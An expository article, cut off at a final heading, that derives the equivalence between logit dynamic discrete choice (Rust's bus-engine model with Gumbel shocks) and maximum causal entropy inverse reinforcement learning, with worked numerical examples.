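# The correspondence between logit dynamic discrete choice and maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning

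## Background: choice over time and the problem of inferring rewards

Dynamic discrete choice (DDC) is the econometric study of people who repeatedly choose from a short list of options and look ahead when they choose, such as a worker deciding each year whether to retire or a maintenance manager deciding each month whether to replace a bus's engine. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that takes recorded behaviour, usually an expert's, and infers a reward that would explain it. Economists and computer scientists developed the two subjects separately and in different vocabularies, but the standard forms of both contain the same model of behaviour, which gives the same choices the same probabilities.

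Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe economists as inferring rewards to predict behaviour and welfare after a change such as a new tax, and machine-learning researchers as inferring them to train agents for tasks where nobody has managed to write down a reward. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives an example from each field. A health economist wants to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit when they choose treatments. An engineer who watches expert helicopter pilots wants a reward from which a learning algorithm could reproduce their flying. In both cases, the data contain situations, choices and what came next, but not the reward.

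### Markov decision processes

Both fields model choice over time as a Markov decision process (MDP). In each period, the agent observes a state s, picks an action a from a finite set, receives a reward r(s,a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). The process is called "Markov" because the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. The past can still matter, because the modeller can include relevant history in the state, such as an engine's mileage.

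A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t periods away count β^t times as much as the same reward now. With β = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten periods from now is worth about 0.35 today, and a reward of 1 in every period forever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. (Economists mostly say "decision rule", because to them a policy is a tax or a regulation. In an MDP the word always means the rule.) The value of a policy in state s is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from there:

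V_π(s) = E_π[ Σ_t β^t r(s_t, a_t) | s_0 = s ]

V(s), without the subscript, is the highest value that any policy attains. The quantity that matters for a decision is Q(s,a), the value of taking action a now and behaving optimally ever after:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Aguirregabiria and Mira (2007), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models*, a survey for economists, call the same object the choice-specific value function. An optimal agent takes the action with the highest Q, so V(s) = max_a Q(s,a). Substituting one line into the other gives the Bellman equation:

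V(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

The equation reduces a choice among infinitely long plans to a comparison of a few numbers in each state, but V appears on both sides.

One of the smallest examples with a real decision is an engine that is either lightly worn (L) or heavily worn (H). Each period, its owner keeps or replaces it. Transitions are deterministic, and the discount factor β is 0.9.

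| State | Action | Reward now | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | keep | 0 | H |
| L | replace | −2 | L |
| H | keep | −1 | H |
| H | replace | −2 | L |

In state H, replacing the engine costs 1 more today than keeping it but gives the owner a light engine tomorrow. Replacing is better if 0.9 × [V(L) − V(H)] exceeds 1, but the owner does not yet know V. Some policies are easy to value without knowing V. An owner who replaces the engine in every period pays 2 each time, which gives a discounted value of −20 from either state, so the optimal policy must be worth at least that much.

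The textbook way to find V is to guess it, put the guess into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, take the result as the next guess, and repeat. Each pass multiplies the largest error across states by at most β, so the guesses converge to a single solution from any starting point. Convergence is slow when β is near 1. At β = 0.9, it takes 22 passes to guarantee that the largest error falls by a factor of ten.

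Value iteration often finds the optimal policy long before the values converge, because decisions depend on comparisons between values, and these can be right while the values are still far off. Christensen and Kiefer (2005), in *Investment in Advertising Campaigns and Search*, describe a firm that faces low or high demand and chooses each period whether to run a campaign. In low demand it earns 7 without a campaign and 4 with one, and in high demand it earns 11 and 7. A campaign raises the chance of high demand next period to 0.85, from 0.1 if demand is low now and 0.5 if it is high. With a discount factor of β = 0.75, the optimal policy is to advertise only when demand is low. Value iteration reaches this policy in the fourth round and keeps it, though the computed value of the low-demand state is then only 20.1. After about fifty rounds that value is near 30.1 and still rising in the fifth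 decimal place.

### The forward problem and the inverse problem

The forward problem is to find a policy given rewards, transition probabilities and a discount factor. Reinforcement learning is one family of methods for solving it, in which an algorithm improves its policy by trial and error. Rawat and Rust use chess as a clear example. The reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and programs that learned by playing against themselves have become better than the best human players.

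In the inverse problem, the analyst can estimate π from a log of behaviour and wants to recover r. Rust (1987) already used the word "inverse" in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, the source of the standard example in DDC. He wrote in a footnote that maintenance researchers start from an objective and derive the best replacement schedule, whereas he would start from the replacements and infer the objective. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined IRL as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior", which is much the same task. Neither field usually tries to recover everything at once. Economists tend to estimate p from the recorded transitions and assume that the agent's beliefs match this estimate (rational expectations), and they often fix β in advance.

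An analyst could estimate the policy π without inferring the reward r, by counting how often people take each action in each state or by fitting a neural network to the pairs of states and actions. Economists call the result a reduced-form model, and machine-learning researchers call the exercise imitation learning or behavioural cloning. This approach needs no assumption that anyone is optimising, but it becomes unreliable when circumstances change. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Discrete Control Processes* (Rust, 1985), an earlier paper on the method behind the engine study, gives the example of a rise in the price of a replacement engine. The price had hardly moved in the past, so the records contained almost no information about how the manager reacts to it. An analyst who knows the manager's costs can change the price in the model and solve the forward problem again to predict the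 manager's response.

In machine learning, the motive for inferring rewards is that they are hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use driving as their example. Drivers trade off many considerations at once, and few could put weights on them, but most can demonstrate the task. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation, and use the demonstrations to learn the task. Both motives depend on r carrying over to new conditions in a way that π does not. How far r carries over is harder to establish, because many different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

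### Why an optimal agent breaks the likelihood

The usual statistical measure of how well a candidate reward fits the log is the likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to the observed data. For an MDP, this is the product of π(a_t|s_t) p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) over all periods. The analyst computes the optimal policy π for each candidate r and keeps the r that makes the log most probable.

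This fails with the ordinary MDP because the optimal policy is deterministic except when actions tie. If the agent randomises in state s, its expected return is Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a), a weighted average of the Q values, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Randomising therefore never helps, and it lowers the expected return unless every action it mixes has the highest Q value. An arbitrarily small change in r can break such ties. Without ties, the optimal policy gives one action probability 1 and the others probability 0.

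Suppose that in a log, the owner of the two-state engine is in state H a hundred times, keeps the engine 99 times and replaces it once. If the owner always chooses optimally, any reward that makes keeping better in H gives the one replacement probability zero, so the whole log has probability zero. The same happens with any reward that makes replacing better, because the 99 keepings then have probability zero. The log is possible only under rewards that make the two actions tie exactly, such as the reward that is zero everywhere. In a tie every mixture of the two actions is optimal, so optimality does not determine the probability of either action.

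Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the Madison (Wisconsin) Metropolitan Bus Company, gave Rust the maintenance history of 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985. Rust's first model used mileage since the last engine replacement as the only state variable. Under the optimal policy in that model, the probability of replacement is 0 below some mileage and 1 above it. Zurcher's replacements, however, came at anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. Differences between kinds of bus explain only part of this range, since the 1975 GMC buses alone ranged from 121,300 to 387,300 miles.

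Rust argued that any randomness has to enter the decision problem that the agent solves. He rejected the obvious fix, adding an error term to the optimal action, as internally inconsistent. The economic part of such a model assumes that the agent optimises, while the statistical part assumes that the same agent deviates from the optimum at random, which the theory does not explain.

Determinism causes a second problem even when the data obey the rule perfectly. In the advertising example, Christensen and Kiefer suppose that an analyst knows everything about the firm except β and observes it forever. The analyst learns only that β is at least about 0.714, because every β above that figure yields the same rule. Christensen and Kiefer use "curse of determinacy" for the broader problem that the model ties each state to a single action when the data rarely do; Rawat and Rust call it statistical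 degeneracy. One solution Christensen and Kiefer consider is to let the analyst record some states or actions wrongly, which removes the zero probabilities. DDC and IRL instead changed the agent's problem so that its solution gives every action some probability.

### The logit formula and entropy

For a single choice with no future attached, economists already had a suitable formula, which Rawat and Rust credit to Daniel McFadden's work of 1973. If option a has payoff u(a), the logit rule gives it the probability

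P(a) = exp(u(a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(u(b)/σ)

where σ is a positive number that sets how noisy the choice is. Machine-learning researchers know the same expression as the softmax. With two options worth 1 and 0, and σ = 1, the better one gets e/(e + 1), about 0.73. Only differences count, so options worth 101 and 100 give the same 0.73. As σ shrinks towards zero the better option's share rises towards 1 and the deterministic chooser returns, and as σ grows the choice approaches a coin flip. However bad an option is, its probability stays above zero, and a single odd observation can no longer wipe out the likelihood.

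Rust showed how McFadden's formula extends to repeated choice, with Q taking the place of u. If actions don't affect the next state, the future term in Q is the same for every action and cancels, which leaves McFadden's original formula. The Bellman equation must also change, because the agent now anticipates its own future choices, which look random to an outside observer. Econometricians model this randomness by giving the agent extra payoffs that the analyst cannot see. They draw these payoffs from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but skewed.

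Machine-learning researchers begin with a measure of randomness instead. The Shannon entropy of a set of probabilities q is

H(q) = −Σ_a q(a) log q(a)

with natural logarithms. A certain choice has entropy 0. A fair coin flip has log 2, about 0.69, the most that two options allow, and the 0.73 to 0.27 split above has about 0.58. If the agent's objective includes σ times this quantity, the argument for a deterministic policy no longer goes through. Shifting a sliver of probability onto a worse action costs the agent in proportion to the sliver, while entropy at first rises faster than that, so some mixing always pays. For choices in sequence the measure that IRL uses is causal entropy, which adds up the randomness in the agent's own decisions, period by period, and leaves out the randomness of the environment.

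## The econometric model: a rational chooser with Gumbel shocks

Rust avoided the zero-probability problem by supposing that the agent knows more than the analyst. The agent sees the full state, a pair (s, ε), but the analyst sees only s. In the bus study, s is the mileage and ε covers whatever else Zurcher knew that month. The agent follows a deterministic rule, but ε can differ between two months with the same s, and so can the choice. Averaging over ε gives the analyst a probability for each action, the conditional choice probability (CCP) π(a|s). Rust published the general theory in 1988 and returned to it in the *Handbook of Econometrics* with *Structural estimation of markov decision processes* (1994).

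### Three assumptions about the shocks

An unrestricted ε could explain any behaviour, so Rust restricted it. His shocks are additive, with one for each action, so action a gives a reward of r(s,a) + ε(a). Aguirregabiria and Mira also require that each shock have mean zero and be able to take any real value. Even a poor action is then sometimes the best one, so every CCP is above zero. A limitation of additive shocks is that they cannot change how the agent trades off the things inside r. Aguirregabiria and Mira point out that in a model of retirement, a shock can make a worker keener to stop working this year, but it cannot make her value extra consumption more than other workers with the same record do.

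Rust also assumed conditional independence, which is a restriction on how the full state evolves:

p(s′, ε′ | s, ε, a) = g(ε′|s′) p(s′|s,a)

Here g is the distribution of the shocks. Today's shocks affect the next observed state only through the action that the agent takes, and they carry no information about tomorrow's shocks beyond what s′ already gives. To see what this buys, take the expected value of next period's problem after action a:

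Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) ∫ V(s′,ε′) g(ε′|s′) dε′

Under conditional independence, the expected future value does not depend on today's ε, so the analyst can solve for values over the observed states alone. With 90 mileage levels and a crude grid of ten values for each of two shocks, the full problem would have 9,000 states instead of 90. Conditional independence also splits the likelihood into choice probabilities π and transition probabilities p, so the analyst can estimate p from the recorded transitions before solving anything. Rust admitted that the assumption is strong. It fails, for example, if a mechanic knows for months that a particular engine is bad.

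The remaining assumption is the distribution. The shocks are independent across actions, and each follows a Gumbel distribution with scale σ and mean zero:

Pr(ε(a) ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x/σ − γ))

Euler's constant, γ ≈ 0.577, makes the mean of the shocks zero. The Gumbel assumption gives explicit formulas, whereas normal shocks would require numerical integration throughout the solution because the largest of several normal variables is not normal. Rust chose the Gumbel distribution largely to save computer time. Economists also use other distributions, but few lead to algebra this short.

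### From Gumbel shocks to the logit rule

Fix a state s. Write w_a for exp(Q(s,a)/σ), S for the sum of the w_a over all actions, and k for e^(−γ). Because of additivity and conditional independence, the agent picks the action with the largest total Q(s,a) + ε(a). Substituting into the Gumbel formula gives the distribution of one total:

Pr(Q(s,a) + ε(a) ≤ x) = exp(−k w_a e^(−x/σ))

The largest total is below x only if all of them are. The shocks are independent, so the probabilities multiply and the exponents add:

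Pr(max_a [Q(s,a) + ε(a)] ≤ x) = exp(−k S e^(−x/σ))

This is the same expression with S in place of w_a, so the maximum of the Gumbel variables is itself Gumbel, with the same scale. A single total has mean Q(s,a), which equals σ log w_a. The maximum must therefore have mean σ log S. Writing V(s) for the average of V(s,ε) over the shocks gives the log-sum formula:

V(s) = σ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/σ)

With two actions both worth 0 and σ = 1, V(s) is log 2, or about 0.69. The agent gets more than 0 on average because it takes whichever action has the larger shock.

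The choice probabilities need one more step. Differentiating the distribution of a single total gives its density at x. Multiply this by the probability that every other total is below x, which is exp(−k (S − w_a) e^(−x/σ)), and rearrange:

(w_a/S) × (k S/σ) e^(−x/σ) exp(−k S e^(−x/σ))

Everything after w_a/S is the density of the maximum, which integrates to 1. What remains is the logit rule:

π(a|s) = w_a/S = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/σ)

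Rust derived the CCP by a more general route, which works for any additive shocks with finite means. A small increase in Q(s,a) raises the agent's average payoff, V(s), by that increase times the probability that the agent takes a, so the CCP is the derivative of V(s) with respect to Q(s,a).

The density calculation also shows what the shock is worth to the agent. The part after w_a/S is the same for every a, so the winning total has the same distribution whichever action wins, and its mean is V(s). Hence Q(s,a) plus the average shock on the occasions when the agent chooses a must equal V(s). Taking logs of the logit rule gives Q(s,a) − V(s) = σ log π(a|s), and so

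E[ε(a) | s, agent chooses a] = −σ log π(a|s)

When the agent chooses an action that it takes half the time, the shock to that action averages 0.69σ. For an action that it takes once in a hundred times, the average is 4.6σ, because the agent usually needs a large shock to choose something it rarely does. Averaged over the actions, weighted by their probabilities under π, the shock to the chosen action is σ times the entropy of π in that state.

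Putting the log-sum into the definition of Q gives the Bellman equation for the whole problem:

V(s) = σ log Σ_a exp( [r(s,a) + β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)] / σ )

When a log-sum replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation, econometricians call the result the smoothed Bellman equation, and machine-learning researchers call it the soft Bellman equation. We can still solve it by starting with a guess and applying the equation repeatedly. Kang proves that if no Q value changes by more than some amount, the log-sum changes by no more than that amount, so each pass multiplies the largest error by at most β. As σ goes to zero, the log-sum approaches the maximum, which gives the ordinary Bellman equation.

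Without shocks, the owner of the two-state engine does best to keep it forever, with V(L) = −9 and V(H) = −10, although replacing in state H is worth only 0.1 less. With Gumbel shocks of scale 1, the values rise to about −4.04 and −4.74, because the owner can now wait for a good moment to replace. The owner replaces a heavily worn engine (H) 41% of the time and a lightly worn one (L) 20%. When the owner replaces in H, the shock to replacing averages −log 0.41, or 0.89.

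### Harold Zurcher's engines

Rust wanted to know whether Zurcher's replacements were consistent with minimising expected discounted costs, and in particular whether Zurcher looked beyond the current month. He used the four newest groups, 104 of the 162 buses, because he had replacement costs for them and the buses within each group ran similar mileages. His sample contained 8,156 monthly decisions, including 60 replacements.

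Rust divided mileage into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. Keeping the engine costs c(x), which rises linearly with mileage x and covers maintenance and the customer goodwill lost in breakdowns. Replacing it costs a fixed sum RC. A shock can represent a failed component, which makes keeping the engine worse that month, or a full workshop, which makes replacing it worse. The shocks also let Rust estimate more cost parameters than his first model, in which he could have estimated at most one from the single mileage threshold.

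For each trial value of the cost parameters, Rust's program solved the soft Bellman equation again and computed the likelihood from the resulting logit probabilities. He named this method the nested fixed point algorithm. On an IBM PC, one solution took about a minute.

The logit rule depends only on Q/σ, so the estimates come in units of σ. Since Rust knew what a replacement cost the company, he could convert the estimates into dollars. The table gives his results for β = 0.9999.

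| Buses | Monthly decisions | Estimated RC, in units of σ (standard error) | Actual replacement cost | Implied σ | Rise in monthly cost per 5,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–1983 models | 3,864 | 11.73 (2.60) | $9,499 | $810 | $3.91 |
| 1975 model | 4,292 | 10.08 (1.58) | $7,513 | $746 | $1.71 |

(Rust's text gives $3.75 for the newer buses, but his estimates multiply out to $3.91.) These estimates may explain why Zurcher replaced the engines of the 1979 buses about 57,600 miles earlier than those of the 1975 buses, although the job cost a quarter more. They imply he believed that running costs rose with mileage more than twice as fast for the newer buses. Rust had no data on operating costs or breakdowns, so he inferred this belief entirely from the replacements. The shocks are also large, with a standard deviation of about $1,040, while a newer bus with 300,000 miles costs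 about $235 a month more to run than one with a fresh engine.

To test whether Zurcher looked ahead, Rust re-estimated the model with β = 0, which describes a manager who compares only this month's costs. On all 104 buses, the forward-looking version fits much better, with a p-value of about 0.0004. (His table has 0.0035, apparently a misprint.) The evidence is weaker than that p-value suggests, because Rust also found strong evidence that the newer buses and the 1975 buses should not share one set of parameters, and the separate p-values are 0.029 for the newer buses and 0.053 for the 1975 buses. He also tested conditional independence by adding last month's decision to the choice model, where it should have no effect. The test rejected conditional independence for the pooled data and the newer buses, but not for the 1975 buses, where the evidence against the short-sighted manager is weakest.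 With a cubic cost function instead of a linear one, the two versions fit almost equally well.

The better argument against the short-sighted model, with β = 0, is that it is implausible. For it to explain the replacements, a newer bus at 300,000 miles would have to cost about $7,500 a month more to run than a bus with a fresh engine. Rust also showed Zurcher curves of the monthly chance of replacement at each mileage and asked which was his. Zurcher picked curves that level off at 7% or 8% after 350,000 miles, as the forward-looking model with linear costs predicts. The short-sighted model's curve passes 20% by 450,000 miles. Zurcher explained that costs rise very slowly with mileage, which makes sense in a workshop that renews parts as they fail.

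In *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, Ferrall (2023) re-estimated Rust's models after resolving discrepancies in how Rust and later users had processed the data. The estimates changed modestly, and the p-values of the tests for short-sightedness barely changed.

Rust then used the model to predict how many engines the company would buy per year at other prices. For the 1975 buses, the forward-looking and short-sighted versions agree at the actual price of parts, $4,343, but the short-sighted version predicts a much larger response to a price change in either direction.

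## The machine-learning model: maximum causal entropy

Machine-learning researchers arrived at the logit rule without giving the agent any hidden payoffs. They were trying to choose among the many rewards that can explain the same behavior. According to Rawat and Rust, Ng and Russell's method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* was to choose a reward under which the expert's policy beats every alternative by a margin. Real demonstrations are often too inconsistent for this, because an expert who sometimes makes mistakes, or who cares about something the analyst did not record, may not be clearly best under any reward.

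### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng found a way to imitate the expert without settling which reward is right. In symbols, their weighted sum of K features, such as a car's speed or its distance from the car in front, is

r(s,a) = θ·f(s,a) = Σ_k θ_k f_k(s,a)

The analyst knows the features f but not the weights θ. The expected discounted reward of a policy is then θ·μ(π), where μ(π) collects the policy's feature counts:

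μ(π) = E_π[ Σ_t β^t f(s_t, a_t) ]

If a policy has the same feature counts as the expert, μ(π) = μ_E, it earns the same expected reward as the expert whatever θ is. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore guarantees performance close to the expert's, but not recovery of the expert's reward function.

However, many policies can have the same feature counts. Suppose a driver can choose between routes of 10, 20 and 30 minutes, travel time is the only feature, and the recorded trips average 15 minutes. The table shows three mixtures of routes that match this average.

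| Mixture | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two shorter routes equally | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Shortest and longest only | 0.750 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.56 |
| Highest entropy | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 | 0.90 |

As with the engine owner's log, an optimal driver could produce this average only if all the routes were equally good, which here requires a weight of zero.

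### Entropy over whole paths

In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed choosing, among the probability distributions that agree with the known facts, the one with the highest entropy. This is the "least committed" distribution, because choosing any other one adds an assumption that the facts do not require. A game gives a further argument for the rule. A forecaster announces probabilities, an adversary picks the true distribution from those that fit the facts, and the forecaster loses −log of the probability she gave to the outcome. She minimizes her worst-case expected loss by announcing the maximum-entropy distribution.

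Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied Jaynes's rule to whole paths, meaning complete sequences of states and actions. Write f_ζ for the total features along path ζ. Among all distributions P whose average features equal the demonstrated ones, they take the distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ). The standard tool for maximising under constraints is the Lagrange multiplier, a price that the maximiser pays for each unit by which it misses a constraint. With a multiplier θ_k on each feature, setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives

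P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Although the problem contained no reward, its solution is the logit rule applied to paths, with θ·f_ζ as the reward of a path. For the driver above, θ is −0.083 per minute, so ten extra minutes multiply the probability of a route by 0.43. Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to model the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, where the outcome of each turn is certain.

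Random outcomes cause trouble, because the agent chooses actions and chance has a say in the path. The exact formula in the 2008 paper averages over every way that chance could fall, which is generally too much to compute. Ziebart and colleagues therefore used an approximation, on the assumption that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. They multiplied the weight of each path by the probabilities of its transitions:

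P(ζ) ≈ exp(θ·f_ζ) × Π_t p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) / Z(θ)

### A sure thing against a lottery

Suppose an agent can take a sure payoff of 0 or enter a lottery that pays +2 or −2 with equal probability. The sure path has weight exp(0) = 1. The winning path has weight e²/2, about 3.69, and the losing path e⁻²/2, about 0.07. Path weighting therefore gives the lottery a probability of 3.76/4.76, or 0.79, although both options have an average payoff of 0. Changing the losing payoff to −100 lowers the lottery's average payoff to −49, but its probability is still about 0.79.

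The formula goes wrong because it treats the path as something the agent can choose, with only a penalty for unlikely outcomes. An outcome with probability 1/2 lowers the path's score by log 2, or 0.69, while winning adds 2. Under the path distribution, the agent wins 98% of the ±2 lotteries, which no real agent could bring about. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives a similar example, in which the model favours a risky shortcut with an even chance of a reward of −100 if the agent discounts the future heavily enough.

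Path entropy would distort the agent's choices even if the model used the lottery's true odds. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of whole paths is the sum of the entropy of the agent's choices and the entropy of the environment's transitions. An agent that maximises its payoff plus the entropy of its path therefore gets a bonus of log 2 from the lottery's coin flip, and would enter the ±2 lottery with probability 2/3.

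The remedy is to count only the agent's own randomness. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, replaced path entropy with causal entropy. With discounting, it is

H_c(π) = E_π[ −Σ_t β^t log π_t(a_t|s_t) ]

The coin flip does not appear in this sum. Both options are worth 0 and neither offers any further choice, so the agent picks the lottery with probability 0.50. If the bad outcome is −100, that probability falls to about e⁻⁴⁹.

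"Causal" means that the probability of an action can depend on the states up to that moment but not on later ones. The more usual conditional entropy takes all the states as given, as if the agent knew them in advance, and the exact formula of 2008 has the same defect. In the ±2 lottery, such an agent enters with probability 0.88 when the lottery is going to win and 0.12 when it is going to lose. These probabilities average to 0.50 only because the lottery is symmetric. If the choice is between a one-in-ten chance of 10 and a sure payoff of 1, which have the same expected value, an agent who knows the outcome in advance gambles with probability 0.34 on average, while causal entropy still gives 0.50.

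*Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues published between these two papers, described their first treatment of random outcomes as approximate. It instead measured the entropy of paths relative to the environment's randomness, which cancels the environment's contribution. The printed recursion seems to be missing a logarithm. With the logarithm restored, it is the recursion of the causal-entropy model.

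### From multipliers to the soft Bellman equation

The causal-entropy problem is to find the policy with the highest H_c(π) among those with μ(π) = μ_E. Take a problem that lasts T periods and let the policy depend on the period. Put a multiplier θ_k on each feature and a multiplier λ_t(s) on the requirement that the probabilities in each state sum to 1:

L = H_c(π) + θ·[μ(π) − μ_E] + Σ_t Σ_s λ_t(s) [Σ_a π_t(a|s) − 1]

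Now collect everything that follows from taking action a in state s at time t, including the entropy of later choices:

Q_t(s,a) = θ·f(s,a) + E_π[ Σ_{k>t} β^{k−t} (θ·f(s_k,a_k) − log π_k(a_k|s_k)) | s_t = s, a_t = a ]

A small change in π_t(a|s) matters only if the agent reaches s at time t. Write ρ_t(s) for β^t times the probability of being there. Setting the derivative of L to zero gives

ρ_t(s) [ Q_t(s,a) − log π_t(a|s) − 1 ] + λ_t(s) = 0

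Divide by ρ_t(s) and write V_t(s) for 1 − λ_t(s)/ρ_t(s), which does not depend on the action. Then

π_t(a|s) = exp( Q_t(s,a) − V_t(s) )

The probabilities sum to 1 only if V_t(s) is the log-sum:

V_t(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q_t(s,a))

The policy is therefore the softmax of Q. It also follows that Q_t(s,a) − log π_t(a|s) equals V_t(s) for every action. The long sum inside Q_t thus collapses to next period's V, which leaves

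Q_t(s,a) = θ·f(s,a) + β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V_{t+1}(s′)

with only θ·f(s,a) in the last period. These are the soft Bellman equations of Rust's model at σ = 1, with θ·f(s,a) as the reward. The multipliers have become reward weights. If the analyst maximises σH_c instead of H_c, the policy stays the same and the multipliers grow by a factor of σ, so the scale of the reward is as arbitrary here as it was for Zurcher's costs.

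In the recursion, path weighting and causal entropy differ in how they average over next states. Path weighting values an action by log Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) exp(V(s′)), the log of an average of exponentials, which gives extra weight to large values. Causal entropy uses the plain average Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′). For the ±2 lottery, path weighting gives 1.33 and causal entropy gives 0. When each action has only one possible outcome, the two formulas agree, and the two models also agree if there is no discounting.

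Setting a derivative to zero may not find the maximum here, because, as Gleave and Toyer warn, the problem is not generally convex in the probabilities π_t(a|s). The feature counts multiply together probabilities from different periods. Ziebart and colleagues avoid this by working with the product of action probabilities along each history, which makes the constraints linear and the entropy concave. Their proof also requires that the model can match the demonstrations while giving every action a positive probability. If the driver above had always taken the 10-minute route, no finite weight θ would match the demonstrations, and θ would go to minus infinity.

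### The dual problem is maximum likelihood

For a given θ, the best policy is the soft policy just derived. If every path starts in s_0, its value of L is

g(θ) = V_θ(s_0) − θ·μ_E

Optimisation theory calls the choice of θ that minimises g the dual problem. It turns out to be the same as a familiar statistical exercise. Since log π_θ(a|s) = Q_θ(s,a) − V_θ(s), the log-probability of the demonstrated actions, with period t weighted by β^t, is

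Σ_t β^t log π_θ(a_t|s_t) = Σ_t β^t [ θ·f(s_t,a_t) + β E[V_θ(s_{t+1})] − V_θ(s_t) ]

Average this over the demonstrations. Each period's β E[V_θ(s_{t+1})] cancels the −V_θ(s_{t+1}) of the period after it, and only the first V survives:

E[ Σ_t β^t log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ] = θ·μ_E − V_θ(s_0) = −g(θ)

Minimising g is therefore the same as maximising the likelihood. Finding the policy with the highest causal entropy that matches the expert's features gives the same θ as assuming soft choice and fitting the weights by maximum likelihood. For the driver, the likelihood method maximises 15θ − log(e^{10θ} + e^{20θ} + e^{30θ}), which again peaks at θ = −0.083.

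The likelihood has no false peaks. For any fixed policy, the expected reward plus entropy is a straight-line function of θ, and V_θ(s_0) is the highest of all these lines, so it is convex. Its slope at θ is the feature counts of the soft policy, which gives the gradient of the log-likelihood:

μ_E − μ(π_θ)

The gradient is the demonstrated feature counts minus the model's expected feature counts. Where it is zero, the two counts match, as the original constraint requires.

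This result applies to what Gleave and Toyer call a discounted likelihood, which equals the ordinary likelihood only when β = 1. At β = 0.9, the twenty-third decision on a path counts about a tenth as much as the first, whereas Rust's likelihood counts every decision equally. Rawat and Rust give the simple gradient for the ordinary likelihood, but that gradient is not exact when β is below 1. If the model is right and its weights can be recovered, the estimates from both likelihoods approach the true weights as the number of demonstrations grows, but they differ in finite samples. The cancellation also requires the transition frequencies in the demonstrations to match p exactly, and in a finite sample they match only approximately.

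Maximum likelihood does not need the reward to be a weighted sum of features. The analyst can use a neural network r_θ(s,a) and replace the features in the gradient with the derivatives of the network's output with respect to θ. Gleave and Toyer note that the maximum-entropy justification no longer applies in this case, because there are no fixed features to match, though the method still seems to work well in practice.

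### Backward and forward passes

To compute the gradient directly, an analyst would have to list every path, and with two actions and a hundred periods there are 2^100 sequences of actions. Ziebart and colleagues compute it in two passes instead. The backward pass starts in the last period, where Q is just the reward, and works back through the soft Bellman equations to give the policy in every state and period. The forward pass starts from the initial state and pushes probability forward:

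D_{t+1}(s′) = Σ_s Σ_a D_t(s) π_t(a|s) p(s′|s,a)

Here D_t(s) is the probability of being in s at time t. The sum of the features, weighted by these probabilities, the policy and β^t, is μ(π_θ). The algorithm moves θ a small step in the direction μ_E − μ(π_θ) and repeats both passes until this difference is close to zero.

The two-state engine has two features, one for replacing the engine and one for keeping a heavily worn one, with true weights of −2 and −1. An owner who starts with a lightly worn engine and follows the soft policy has discounted counts of 3.27 replacements and 3.58 periods of keeping a worn engine. The algorithm starts with both weights at zero, which makes the two choices equally likely and gives counts of 5.00 and 2.25. The gradient is therefore about −1.73 for replacing and +1.33 for keeping, so the first step correctly makes the replacement weight negative but wrongly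 makes the other weight positive. The replacement weight has to fall before the algorithm can learn that keeping a worn engine also has a negative weight. Because the likelihood has a single peak, small steps still converge to −2 and −1.

The same passes work for problems with no final period. If β is below 1, the analyst can iterate the soft Bellman equation to convergence, as in Rust's model, and use one policy for all periods. Without discounting, the values may be infinite even if every state has a negative reward, as Ziebart and colleagues noted in 2008. Suppose that at each step an agent can leave or go round either of two loops. The number of paths doubles with each round, so if the reward for a round is negative but above −log 2, the extra paths outweigh the negative reward and the log-sum is infinite. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average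 Reward* (2026), which concerns games among very many small players, avoids discounting by using the long-run average of −log π per period and matching long-run average features.

Gleave and Toyer treat a finished demonstration as continuing forever in a final state with its own reward. They warn that many programs wrongly fix this reward at zero. If the reward network can output only positive values, a simulated robot then learns to stay upright as long as possible, whatever the demonstrations contain.

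Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal-entropy model on simulated data in 2010. In one test, three agents pursued and avoided one another on a four-by-four grid where moves could fail. The model predicted their moves consistently better than path weighting did. In another, the training data were five imperfect helicopter flights. The margin-based method did badly because no cost function made those flights optimal. Under the true cost, the controller built from the causal-entropy weights always did at least as well as the demonstrator. The third test simulated car mechanics who took the action with the highest value after adding normally distributed noise. The model does not assume normal noise, but it still beat a model based on past frequencies and trained on ten times as much data. In all three tests, Ziebart and colleagues knew the transition probabilities and generated the behaviour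 from optimal policies, so the results do not establish how well the model describes people.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

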